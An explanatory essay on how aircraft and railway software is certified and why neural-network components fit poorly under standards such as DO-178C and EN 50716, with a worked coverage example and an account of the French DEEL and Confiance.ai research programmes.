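# Certifiable and explainable machine learning for aircraft and trains

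## How aircraft and train software is certified today

A product is certified when an authority or an independent assessor accepts, on stated evidence, that it meets the applicable safety rules. For large aircraft, the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Railways have their own authorities, which rely on the opinion of an independent expert. Both industries approve software in much the same way. The developer writes requirements for what the program must do, shows that every part of the program traces to a requirement, and tests the program against the requirements.

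In machine learning, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function until its outputs fit a large set of examples, and nobody designs the individual numbers. Manufacturers want components built this way for tasks that hand-written programs do badly, such as spotting a runway or an obstacle on the track in a camera image. Any scheme for certifying these components has to provide as much confidence in them as the current rules provide in ordinary software.

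### From a hazard to a target rate

A camera in an aircraft's nose may have to find the runway on approach so that the flight computer can line the aircraft up with it. For such a system, the manufacturer must satisfy section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards for large aeroplanes (CS 25.1309 in Europe). The rule requires failures to be rarer the more harm they do, but does not specify how to show this. A method that the authority accepts for showing it is called a means of compliance. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the circular that accompanies the rule, describes one such method and lets applicants propose others. Industry bodies write most of the detailed standards, which have no legal force of their own but matter because the authorities recognise them.

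Certification starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one stopped or gave a wrong answer without anyone noticing. They assign each of these events, called failure conditions, to one of five classes according to its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The class determines how often the condition may occur and the assurance level, which is how rigorous the development must be.

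| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
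| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The targets are order-of-magnitude figures. The FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the target for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, and it asks for no calculation for minor ones. It generally does not regard a calculation alone as enough to show that a catastrophic condition will not occur.

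A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one event in more than 110,000 years of continuous flight. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the number is derived. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

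Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), two of whom worked on autonomous flight at the company Xwing, give a worked example for the runway camera in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. Their hazard table, which they call notional, classes "runway not detected" as major, which makes it level C, with a permitted probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. The same table classes an erroneous pitch angle as catastrophic, which makes it level A. The camera gets the lower level because it is a small part of a larger system. It does not move the controls, and conventional software bounds and monitors its output.

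Their figure of 10⁻⁴ per approach looks lenient, though. When a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA counts it per flight and divides by one hour to get an hourly rate, which makes their figure ten times the FAA's for a major condition. Missing a runway is also less serious than reporting one some way to the side of its true position. That second failure would need its own line in the table, and its class would depend on what else on board could catch the mistake.

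No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, so designers have to provide a second channel or some way of containing the damage. The FAA treats multiple failures as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. That would be hard to show for two identical cameras with a design flaw that blinds both in low sun.

### Why hardware gets a rate and software gets a level

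ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE and now in edition B, applies to the aircraft and its systems. It covers which system performs each function, what each system must do, and which assurance level applies. Its companion, ARP4761, gives methods of safety analysis, such as fault trees. DO-178C covers software and DO-254 covers electronic hardware. The US body RTCA publishes both, and the European body EUROCAE publishes equivalents as ED-12C and ED-80. In the landing system, ARP4754 would govern the decision to use a camera, a computer and some back-up, DO-254 would govern the design of any special chip in the computer, and DO-178C would govern the program the computer runs.

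In its circular, the FAA cites ARP4754 without an edition letter and asks applicants to use the latest version. DO-178C dates from December 2011 and is still the edition in use. EASA recognises it as a means of compliance in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), its guidance on airborne software. The FAA does the same in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which it lists as active.

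Hardware and software fail for different reasons. Nobody can predict when a particular solder joint will crack or a memory chip will die, but engineers can estimate how often this happens across thousands of similar parts and use those rates to calculate the probability of the failure condition. Software does not wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the first day and has an effect whenever the inputs that trigger it recur. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the European software standard for railways, therefore defines all software faults as systematic, while hardware faults can also be random. If two computers run the same program on the same inputs, a mistake in the program affects both at once, so the duplication that protects against random hardware failures does not protect against software faults.

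Engineers used to guard against design errors by testing systems exhaustively, which the FAA says may still be adequate for simple systems. In complex systems, they either cannot determine all the possible states or would need an impractical number of tests to cover them. For these systems, the authorities accept development assurance, which consists of planned, systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe a possible malfunction, the more thorough these actions must be.

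A level A program therefore has no failure rate of its own. The 10⁻⁹ figure applies to the failure condition, and the evidence for the software is the discipline with which people developed it. Under DO-254, complex chips need similar discipline in their design, because they can also contain design mistakes, on top of failure rates for the physical parts. A disciplined development process is only indirect evidence, as the standards bodies acknowledge. CENELEC concedes that nobody yet knows how to prove that a safety-related program of any real complexity is free of faults.

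### Requirement tracing and structural coverage

Suppose the landing system contains a small conventional program that decides whether the autopilot may use the runway position from the camera. One of its requirements might be to allow this only if the camera is working properly and either two successive images agree or the pilot has confirmed the runway.

DO-178C requires developers to link each software requirement to the code that implements it, the test cases that check that code, and the test results. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain this process, called requirement tracing, in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a paper from Airbus and the University of Toulouse. Developers follow the links from requirements to code to show that nothing was left out, and from code back to requirements to show that every line on board has a requirement to justify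 it.

Testers derive their tests from the requirements, then check those tests by measuring structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercised. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there. The type of coverage required depends on the software's level. Level C requires statement coverage, which LDRA, a vendor of testing tools, defines as every executable statement having run at least once. Level B also requires decision coverage, which LDRA defines as every decision point having taken each of its possible outcomes at least once. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own.

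The camera requirement has three conditions. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Camera healthy | Images agree | Pilot confirmed | Position used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the camera is healthy, and this changes the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same effect for whether the images agree, and tests 3 and 4 for whether the pilot confirms. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy decision coverage, because they produce both outcomes of the decision. But if the programmer had forgotten the pilot's confirmation, both would still pass, and only test 4 would expose the omission. Testing every combination would take eight tests here, and the number doubles with each added condition, whereas the minimum for MC/DC grows by one.

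Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites a survey in which many aviation developers considered the coverage requirement difficult to meet and exorbitantly expensive. Even with full coverage, a program can pass every test while faithfully implementing a software requirement that is wrong, and more testing does not remove this limit. ARP4754 therefore has engineers validate the requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, before anyone relies on them.

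Approval is the last step. Under EASA's guidance, the applicant plans and carries out activities that satisfy every objective DO-178C sets for the software's level. It submits a prescribed part of the resulting records to the agency and keeps the rest ready for inspection. An applicant may use a different method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it.

### The railway counterpart

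European rail standards follow the same outline. The two parts of EN 50126 set out the process for the whole system, from identifying hazards and assessing risks to giving each subsystem its safety requirements. EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic systems for signalling. EN 50716, a CENELEC standard from November 2023, now covers software. It replaced EN 50128 for signalling and EN 50657 for software on board trains, and national bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. Many research papers cite the superseded EN 50128.

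The safety integrity level (SIL) serves the same purpose as the assurance level. The grades run from SIL 4, the strictest, down to SIL 1, with Basic Integrity below that. Engineers set the system's level according to risk and derive the software's level from it. CENELEC requires one set of techniques for SIL 1 and 2 and another for SIL 3 and 4, so the five grades amount to three sets of requirements for programmers.

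Those demands appear in tables that rate each technique from mandatory down to "not recommended". Tracing is highly recommended at SIL 1 and 2 and mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. Statement coverage is highly recommended from SIL 1, and at SIL 3 and 4 developers should test more thoroughly, for example by covering every branch together with the compound conditions. The tables rate artificial intelligence and machine learning as not recommended from SIL 1 to SIL 4. EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body, announces a draft amendment that would clarify those provisions without changing the technical requirements.

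Railway practice places particular emphasis on who checks the software. The people who verify and validate it must not be those who specified, designed or wrote it, and at SIL 3 and 4 the validator must not report to the project manager. From SIL 1 upwards there must also be an assessor, who may work for the supplier, the customer or a third party but must be organisationally independent of everyone with another role in the project.

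The developer gathers the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), the system and its safety case must undergo an independent safety assessment before anyone can apply for safety approval. The expert assessing them can ask for more evidence if the first submission is unconvincing. European law separately defines the acceptable risk for a change to the railway as a whole.

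### How a camera learns to find a runway

For the part of the landing system that processes images, Vidot and colleagues doubt that text, or even a formal model, could describe every way a runway may appear in different weather and light and through different sensors. Engineers therefore collect images, perhaps millions, and have people or other instruments label each one with the runway's position. Offline supervised learning means training on these labelled examples and finishing before the system enters service. Most certification work leaves aside other kinds of learning, including systems that keep learning in operation. Delseny and colleagues call this restriction a reasonable first step.

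The usual tool is a neural network. To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A unit in the network multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. Many units side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer of the runway network might give eight numbers, the image coordinates of the runway's four corners. The arithmetic is simple, but the network may have millions of weights, and its ability to find runways depends on their values.

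Training sets those values. Write the network as a function *h*, with θ for the whole list of weights, so that *h*θ(*x*) is its output for an image *x*. For each training image *x*ᵢ there is a label *u*ᵢ. A loss function ℓ measures how far the output is from the label, for instance by adding up the squared distances between the predicted and the marked corners. Training looks for weights that make the average loss over all *n* examples small:

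(1/*n*) · Σ ℓ(*h*θ(*x*ᵢ), *u*ᵢ)

The computer begins with more or less random weights and computes the loss on a batch of images. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss. It changes all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times.

Delseny and colleagues describe three errors that make a trained network fall short of the ideal function. The approximation error arises because the chosen type of network may be unable to represent the ideal function, whatever its weights. The estimation error arises because the training images are only a sample of what the camera will capture. The optimisation error arises because the search for weights may stop at values that are only better than their neighbours. More data helps with the estimation error but does little for the other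 two.

A large enough network can reach a low loss on its training images and still do badly on new ones, so developers split the data into three sets. They use the training set to determine the weights and the validation set to compare design choices that training does not settle, such as the number of layers or the size of each weight adjustment. Each time they pick the version that scores best on the validation set, that score overstates performance on new images a little more, so the final measurement needs a test set that played no part in any choice. Durand and colleagues propose that a quality or certification team hold the test set where the developers cannot see it, with records to show that none of its images leaked into development.

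All three data sets should reflect the operational design domain, which is the stated conditions in which the function is meant to work, such as weather, light, speed and location. Good camera performance on a thousand sunny approaches to Toulouse is little evidence of how the camera will perform on approaches to Bergen in December.

When the results are good enough, the team freezes the weights. The network then does the same arithmetic on every image, so the same image always gives the same answer. In that respect it is as predictable as any other program on board. But the existing standards begin to fit poorly because no individual weight can be traced to a requirement.

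## Why learned components do not fit the existing standards

The case against certifying a learned component, meaning one or more trained models and the data processing around them, has three premises:

1. Confidence in critical software rests on tracing each piece of the design to a requirement that a person wrote.
2. Nobody can trace trained weights in this way.
3. No accepted substitute gives equal confidence.

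If all three are true, no authority can yet certify a learned component at the highest assurance levels.

The aviation industry made most of this argument itself, in two documents. The first was *AFE 87* (2020), a report from the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) at Texas A&M University. Airbus, Boeing, Thales and other manufacturers took part in the project, as did NASA and the FAA. *AFE 87* concluded that existing tools and processes could not certify safety-critical systems that contain learned components, because data sets were replacing written requirements and the usual ways of understanding a design's structure did not suit neural networks.

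The second document, numbered AIR6988 by SAE and ER-022 by EUROCAE, came from a joint committee that the two standards bodies had set up in 2019. In SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the committee assessed whether each of the standards for software, hardware and whole systems was compatible with machine learning. The announcement of EUROCAE's *ER-022* (2021) describes it as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used".

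In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, summarise the committee's concerns. The current standards do not allow for specifications made of data, and gaps in the training data can cause behaviour that conventional checks struggle to find. Engineers may be unable to explain what the component does, and its statistical performance figures are hard to combine with conventional systems around it. According to the paper, EASA and the FAA both endorse these concerns.

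### Following a process does not measure reliability

One objection to the first premise is that nobody ever measured the reliability of traced software. AVSI concedes this and says that safety assessments rely on an unstated assumption that the work required at each assurance level leaves too few design errors to matter. A manufacturer could fairly complain if an authority asked its network to match a failure rate that no conventional program has ever had to demonstrate.

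The conventional methods have nonetheless proved very effective at limiting design errors, according to AVSI, which for that reason considers it arguably justified to assess software without a failure rate. But that record comes from programs that people designed, so it provides little evidence about learned ones.

Besides tracing, confidence comes from reviews, tests and independent checks, all of which developers can apply to a network. But tracing and structural coverage also support the claim that the software does nothing except what its requirements specify. Tests against requirements are weak evidence for that claim, because testers look for the behaviour they expect. Manufacturers cannot solve this by testing for longer either. AVSI cites a 1993 argument by Butler and Finelli that testing alone cannot practicably reach the confidence that safety-critical software needs.

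The first premise is therefore too strong as worded, but a weaker version holds. Without some view of a component's internals, there is little to rule out unintended behaviour. This also affects the rest of the aircraft. AVSI warns that, for learned components, designers may have to rethink running copies of one program on several computers, because this is acceptable only if they trust the program.

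### Where the chain of requirements breaks

DO-178C distinguishes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposes treating the trained network as the low-level requirements, much as the industry already treats graphical design models. Programmers can then trace the code to the network, since each multiplication in one corresponds to a multiplication in the other. The paper shows that training breaks the link between the network and the high-level requirements, which are ordinary text such as "find the runway in rain".

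The written requirements cannot be traced to specific parts of the network. Nobody can identify the weights that detect runways in rain, or any that serve no requirement. Pruning, in which engineers delete the weights that contribute least to the output, is at most a partial remedy. AVSI compares it to removing dead code and says it can often remove more than 90% of a network with little loss of performance. But a weight that strongly influences the output may still do something that nobody asked for, and pruning would leave it in place.

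DO-178C has a category for data files, such as configuration tables, that change what a program does without changing its code. Developers might try to avoid the problem by putting a network's weights in this category, but they must verify all the behaviour that results from a file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that practical for a small table but impossible for a large network.

The missing link does not matter at level D, because DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements there. Dmitriev and colleagues checked each objective in the standard and found that a network trained offline could meet all those that apply at that level. The written requirements must be accurate and consistent, and tests must cover all of them. The finished program must pass those tests on the computer it will actually run on, with both normal and abnormal inputs. A talk hosted by NASA, *Machine-Learning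 for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, presents a workflow intended to meet the existing objectives at level C too, where tracing does apply.

The second premise also has exceptions higher up the scale. Some networks copy a function that engineers have already specified completely, such as one that replaces a large table of collision-avoidance advice. The individual weights are still obscure, but engineers can compare the network's answer with the correct one for every entry in the table. They can therefore check directly much of what tracing was meant to establish, although the network also gives answers for inputs that lie between the entries. No table lists the right answer for every image the runway camera could take, which is why the manufacturer wanted a network.

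### Full coverage from one test

Structural coverage is supposed to reveal what the requirements-based tests missed. A network with two neurons is enough to show why it fails to.

Suppose the network receives an aircraft's sideways offset from the runway centreline in metres, *x*, which is positive to the right and negative to the left. It must output the distance from the line, whichever side the aircraft is on. The training examples from the right cover every distance, but those from the left all happen to come from aircraft exactly 10 metres out. Training could then produce this:

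```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, -2x - 10)
distance = a + b
```

The network matches every training example exactly, so its loss is zero. A tester tries *x* = 10. The first neuron gives 10, the second gives 0, and the answer of 10 metres is correct. All three statements have run, so statement coverage is 100%. If the processor computes a maximum in a single instruction, the code contains no decisions, so even the coverage required at level A would need no further test.

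Yet the tester has learned almost nothing about the second neuron, because it would have given 0 in this test with any negative weight and any negative constant. The same thing happens in large networks. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "a single randomly picked test input" covered all the code.

The programmer could instead write each neuron as a branch:

```
if x > 0: a = x
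else: a = 0
if -2x - 10 > 0: b = -2x - 10
else: b = 0
distance = a + b
```

Now the test at *x* = 10 misses two statements, and full coverage requires a second test with the aircraft more than 5 metres to the left. Most such tests would expose the fault. But if the tester takes the second case from the same recordings as the training data, *x* will be −10, and the network will pass again. The two tests together run every statement and make every decision both true and false, which also satisfies MC/DC because each decision has only one condition.

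| Aircraft position | First neuron | Second neuron | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m right (test 1) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 m left (test 2) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 m left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 m left | 0 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

When the aircraft is 5 metres to the left, the network places it exactly on the centreline. Both neurons then output zero, which happened in neither test. Testing every combination of neurons switched on and off is impractical because the number of possible combinations doubles with each added neuron. A network with 300 neurons, which is tiny for image processing, has about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations.

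The two versions of the code give identical answers for every input, but one needs twice as many tests as the other. In the conventional program that decides whether to use the camera, a branch corresponds to part of the requirement, such as the pilot's confirmation, so an untested branch means that some intended behaviour has not been tested. A branch in the network depends only on whether a sum is positive and does not correspond to part of the requirement in this way.

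A competent tester would find this fault by trying a range of distances on both sides, which is easy when the input is a single number. But nobody can list the equivalent range of cases for a camera image, and the coverage figure does not show that some are missing.

### A frozen network is deterministic

A network can be hard to understand and still give repeatable results. The two-neuron network gives the same wrong answer at 5 metres left every time. People often also complain that networks are non-deterministic and so cannot fit standards that rely on repeatable tests. AVSI comes close to this when it doubts claims of repeatability even for a network that no longer learns, because engineers may not fully understand its internal states. Bezzecchi and colleagues, however, describe the outputs of such systems as "neither random nor unpredictable". The slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's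 *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which present the committee's draft standard, treat a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect.

Part of the confusion comes from training, which does involve chance. Two training runs on the same data can produce different weights, but the aircraft carries only one of the results. Error rates are also easy to misread. If a network misses one runway in a thousand, it misses particular images and will miss them again whenever they recur. The errors are therefore systematic, like other software faults, and the rate reflects how often such images occur in flight.

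AVSI warns that even a slight change to the input can produce an unexpected and wrong output, and a camera in flight hardly ever takes exactly the same picture twice. A learned component may therefore give different answers for two images that look identical to a pilot, even though it always gives the same answer for the same image. Repeating a test with the same image would not reveal this problem.

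A network's behaviour can vary if it keeps learning in service, because its weights change. Some parallel processors may also add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes how the results are rounded. Developers can deal with these rounding differences through their choice of hardware and code.

### Substitutes for tracing and coverage

The third premise describes the state of the art, so it can stop being true. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) reviewed 217 papers and stated that no certification method for machine learning yet existed. EASA was already developing learning assurance, which moves scrutiny from the design to the data and training, and it extended its guidance in 2024. The SAE and EUROCAE committee has been drafting a similar standard, and NASA (2024) has listed the evidence that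 would be needed to assure a frozen, offline-trained network.

A more radical alternative, the Overarching Properties framework from the FAA and NASA, drops the fixed list of objectives. An applicant instead argues, in whatever way it can, that the product has three properties. Intent means that the defined behaviour is what people want. Correctness means that the implementation behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the implementation beyond the definition has no unacceptable effect on safety.

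This removes the formal demand for tracing but leaves the problem that tracing was meant to solve. AVSI says the three properties are no easier to argue for than before. To show innocuity for the two-neuron network, somebody would still have to discover what it does at 5 metres left. Tambon and colleagues add that the framework is harder to enforce because it has no clear checklist.

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) tries the properties on a system that recognises which LED is plugged into an aircraft computer from its current and voltage. Aircraft might use it for cabin lighting, at level D, or for emergency lighting, at level A. Writing out the argument exposed several "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt that it holds. This suggests the framework is good at finding weaknesses, but it also shows how much can be missing even when the task is simple and the measurements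 come from a laboratory.

None of the proposed standards yet covers the highest assurance levels. The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 covers only offline supervised learning, and applicants cannot use it above level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA will not at first accept learned components at those levels. The agency expects to revisit the limit as assurance techniques improve.

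## The French research programmes and the properties they identified

Since 2018, French researchers and manufacturers have been working on the evidence that a standard for learned components would need. Most of this work took place in DEEL, which joins teams in Toulouse and Quebec, and Confiance.ai, which worked from Toulouse and Saclay, near Paris. Companies helped fund both programmes and supplied test problems from their own businesses.

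### DEEL and ANITI

IRT Saint Exupéry, a Toulouse research institute whose members are companies and academic bodies, started DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) in September 2018. The Quebec side began in May 2019 according to IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project*, although Université Laval's news site, ULaval Nouvelles, reported its formal launch only in September 2020. The Quebec side had 7.5 million Canadian dollars, 20 research teams from five universities, and four aerospace companies: Bell Textron, Bombardier, CAE and Thales Canada. Its scientific leader, François Laviolette, said the aim was to certify "hors de tout doute" (beyond all doubt) that an AI would do what it should, which is more than the authorities ask of ordinary software.

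The first phase ran until 2023 with a budget of €30 million and 27 partners, 15 of them from industry. IRT Saint Exupéry counts more than 80 publications, eight software libraries and over 100 deliveries to industrial partners. Researchers shared a site with the manufacturers' engineers, who brought problems and took results back. A four-year second phase began in January 2024. It extends the earlier results to text and to combinations of text and images. It also covers reinforcement learning (where a system learns from rewards for its actions), which the current SAE and EUROCAE draft leaves out.

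DEEL became part of the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI), a wider academic body that the government chose in April 2019 as one of four national AI institutes. In May 2024, ANITI won a second round of state support as one of nine "AI clusters", and it formally launched this second phase in July 2025 (ANITI, 2025). It now has 19 research chairs and eight larger programmes modelled on DEEL. Its research plan focuses on making the latest generation of AI models trustworthy enough for sectors such as transport.

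The cluster's budget is less clear. Université de Toulouse's *ANITI, pionnier dans l'IA de confiance, devient un cluster labellisé par l'État* (2024) gave a figure of €70 million. Six months later, ANITI's scientific and operations directors forecast €90 million in *Artificial And Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute* (Gratton and Redon, 2024), but this included targets of €30 million from industry and €10 million from the region. France's state auditor, the Cour des comptes, records €20 million from the state in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). It puts private co-financing at 20%, the minimum for the scheme and the lowest share of the nine clusters.

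The auditor also found that the state had cut the clusters' funding by 20% and shortened it by two years, and that the money mainly pays for temporary posts. Such short-term funding is poorly suited to work on certification, which can take longer than most research contracts last. The SAE and EUROCAE committee took six years to reach the draft it presented in 2025.

Two researchers from ONERA, the French state aerospace laboratory, helped to write DEEL's white paper on certification. ONERA, IRT Saint Exupéry and a Toulouse mathematics institute also share a chair on measuring uncertainty, which ANITI selected for its cluster bid.

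### Confiance.ai and its successor

Confiance.ai ran from January 2021 to September 2024 as the technical part of a government "grand challenge" to secure and certify AI-based systems. IRT SystemX, an institute similar to IRT Saint Exupéry, led it. ActuIA's *Confiance.ai* puts the programme's funding at €45 million. CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* names 13 founding members: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales, Valeo, the research bodies CEA and Inria, and the two IRTs. None was a railway operator or train builder.

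While DEEL had concentrated on the mathematics of particular properties, Confiance.ai tried to create a method for engineering systems with learned components, from first specification to use in service. By March 2024 it had published 120 documents and assembled more than 60 software components, about half of which it had developed. Its partners hoped that the method would become a de facto standard worldwide.

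Companies tested the method on their own problems:

- Air Liquide used it to improve a system that counts gas bottles at night and in rain or snow, and reached a precision above 98%.
- Renault evaluated a camera system that inspects welds on vehicle frames, because its quality managers were reluctant to rely on the system for critical welds.
- Thales worked on detecting objects in aerial images.

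At a precision of 98%, two in every hundred detections are false. That may be acceptable in a stock count, but the runway camera in Durand and colleagues' example must not fail more than once in 10,000 approaches. The tests therefore showed that engineers can apply the method to real products, but they provided far less evidence than a critical aircraft function needs.

The programme's successor is the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit founded in Brussels in September 2025. Air Liquide, IRT SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales led the year of preparation before it. According to its *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025), the association inherited more than 130 guidelines and 50 tools, and over 30 organisations had joined. It maintains the tools as open-source software and runs public competitions. In a competition on weld inspection,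 the best overall "trust score" rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand entries. Each competition's industrial sponsor chooses what goes into the score, so the score measures progress on that company's problem and has no fixed relation to an assurance level.

For 2026, the association planned to recruit members across Europe, add tools and contribute to standards. IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI* describes new research on generative AI and hybrid AI.

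### The 2021 white paper

DEEL addressed certification most directly in the white paper by Delseny and colleagues. Its 28 contributors included aviation specialists from Airbus, Safran, Thales and the French defence procurement agency, railway engineers from SNCF, and car engineers from Renault and Continental. An EASA expert reviewed the second version without committing the agency. Some members of the group also sat on the EUROCAE committee that is now drafting the aviation standard.

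They considered systems at every level of criticality, but only offline supervised learning. They also left out cybersecurity and most questions about how to implement a trained model in software and hardware. They started from the question "What properties should a ML-based system possess to be certified?"

The group first tried to trace how each of a developer's choices affects safety. For example, if a developer sets all the weights' starting values to zero, the units in a layer receive the same adjustments and cannot learn different things. But training is so opaque that the group could not determine how such a mistake affects the safety of the whole system. It settled for intermediate properties, which are easier to connect to design choices and still matter for safety.

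The group considered the resulting eight "high-level properties" together "necessary (but not sufficient)". The table gives their definitions, lightly reworded. It also includes one of the group's open questions for each property that the group listed as a main challenge.

| Property | Definition | A question left open in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | The extent to which someone independent can examine how the system was developed and verified | Not a separate challenge |
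| Data quality | The extent to which data have no defects and have the desired features | How can developers prove that a data set represents the operational design domain? |
| Explainability | The extent to which humans can come to understand the model's behaviour | How much of it does certification need? |
| Maintainability | The ability to extend or improve a system while it still meets the requirements that have not changed | Not a separate challenge |
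| Resilience | The ability of a system to keep operating when an error or fault has occurred | How can it recognise wrong inputs, or inputs from outside its domain? |
| Robustness | Globally, the ability to perform the intended function despite abnormal or unknown inputs; locally, the extent to which similar inputs get equivalent responses | How should engineers measure the similarity of two images? |
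| Specifiability | The extent to which a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely | How can developers find behaviour that training added? |
| Verifiability | The ability to evaluate an implementation of requirements and determine whether it meets them | When can testers stop? |

The seventh main challenge, probabilistic assessment, is a result of safety engineers and machine learning specialists using probability differently, not a property of the system. Safety engineers need to know the chance of a dangerous failure per hour of flight, while machine learning specialists usually measure average error over a set of examples. Converting one into the other requires knowing how often each kind of input will occur in service.

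The group also looked for older technologies that authorities had certified despite similar problems. One was the Kalman filter, a program that estimates an aircraft's position by combining predictions with noisy measurements. Like a network, it depends on data as well as code, so checking the code is not enough. DO-229, a standard for satellite navigation, prescribes the type and number of tests. This works because engineers have precise statistics on satellite errors and on how the atmosphere disturbs the signals. To do the same for learned components, the industry would need a separate standard for every function. For a camera, it would also need comparable statistics on everything the camera might see.

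Commercial processors were another precedent, because they are so complex that aircraft manufacturers treat them partly as black boxes. But a processor has a precisely defined set of instructions, and millions of devices may have used it for years while its maker published the known errors. A runway detector has a much less well-defined range of inputs, and it would have no such service history when it first needed approval.

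### Certifying the process or the product

Delseny and colleagues distinguish two ways to use the eight properties. In process-based certification, the applicant provides assurance by completing a prescribed set of development activities. Most current standards, including DO-178C, take this approach. Developers would show specifiability when they write the requirements, resilience in the safety assessment, and robustness during verification. In property-based certification, the applicant shows that the finished product has a predefined set of properties, whatever process produced it.

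For the runway camera, an assessor following the first approach would ask whether the team checked the labels and kept the test images from the developers. An assessor following the second would ask whether the detector finds runways in rain and whether it ever mistakes a motorway for a runway.

The second approach includes the FAA's Overarching Properties of intent, correctness and innocuity, which the agency began developing in 2016. EASA explored a similar idea, the abstraction layer, but built it up from the existing requirements of DO-178C and DO-254. Delseny and colleagues consider the FAA's properties too abstract to use without further detail, and they expect the abstraction layer to need additions for machine learning as well.

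Process-based certification relies on a record built up with conventional software. Property-based certification does not depend on that record, but somebody must show that the list of properties is complete. For example, specifiability helps an applicant argue for intent, and verifiability and robustness help with correctness, but none of the eight properties corresponds directly to innocuity, which concerns anything the component does beyond its definition. The closest match is the open question about behaviour that training added.

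The white paper therefore allows combining the two, which is more convincing than either alone. A record of careful data collection cannot show that a detector works, and good test results are weak evidence if the developers had already seen the test images.

Confiance.ai adopted the assurance case, a method that several industries already used, to write down the property-based part of the argument. Engineers break a property such as robustness into smaller claims until they can support each one with a test, an analysis or a proof. IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.AI Project* describes how researchers built this method into Capella, an engineering tool for modelling systems, so that the argument stays linked to the design. The institute says it uses the method because trust in AI cannot yet rest only on standards and established practice. Engineers can use the method to see which evidence is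 missing, but an assessor still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### What the programmes delivered

The programmes' clearest success is a set of public tools. DEEL's open-source libraries help engineers explain a network's outputs, attach prediction sets to them, limit the network's sensitivity to small changes in its input, recognise unfamiliar images, and find the training examples behind an error. DEEL also released a data set of runway images. Applicants can use all of these to produce evidence for a certification file, and critics can use them to check that evidence.

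Their influence on standards is harder to establish. DEEL's engineers brought their analysis to the EUROCAE committee, and Confiance.ai's successor has a working group that contributes to the international and European standards bodies ISO and CEN-CENELEC. Université de Toulouse lists "defining standards with the certification authorities" among ANITI's results. This is good evidence that the researchers took part in the drafting, but it doesn't show that any requirement in an adopted standard exists because of their work.

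The same list includes methods "allowing the certification" of AI models for complex functions such as collision avoidance. A method can support an application before any authority has accepted it, and the programmes do not report any approved aircraft or train function. They also did not produce a means of compliance that a manufacturer could simply follow.

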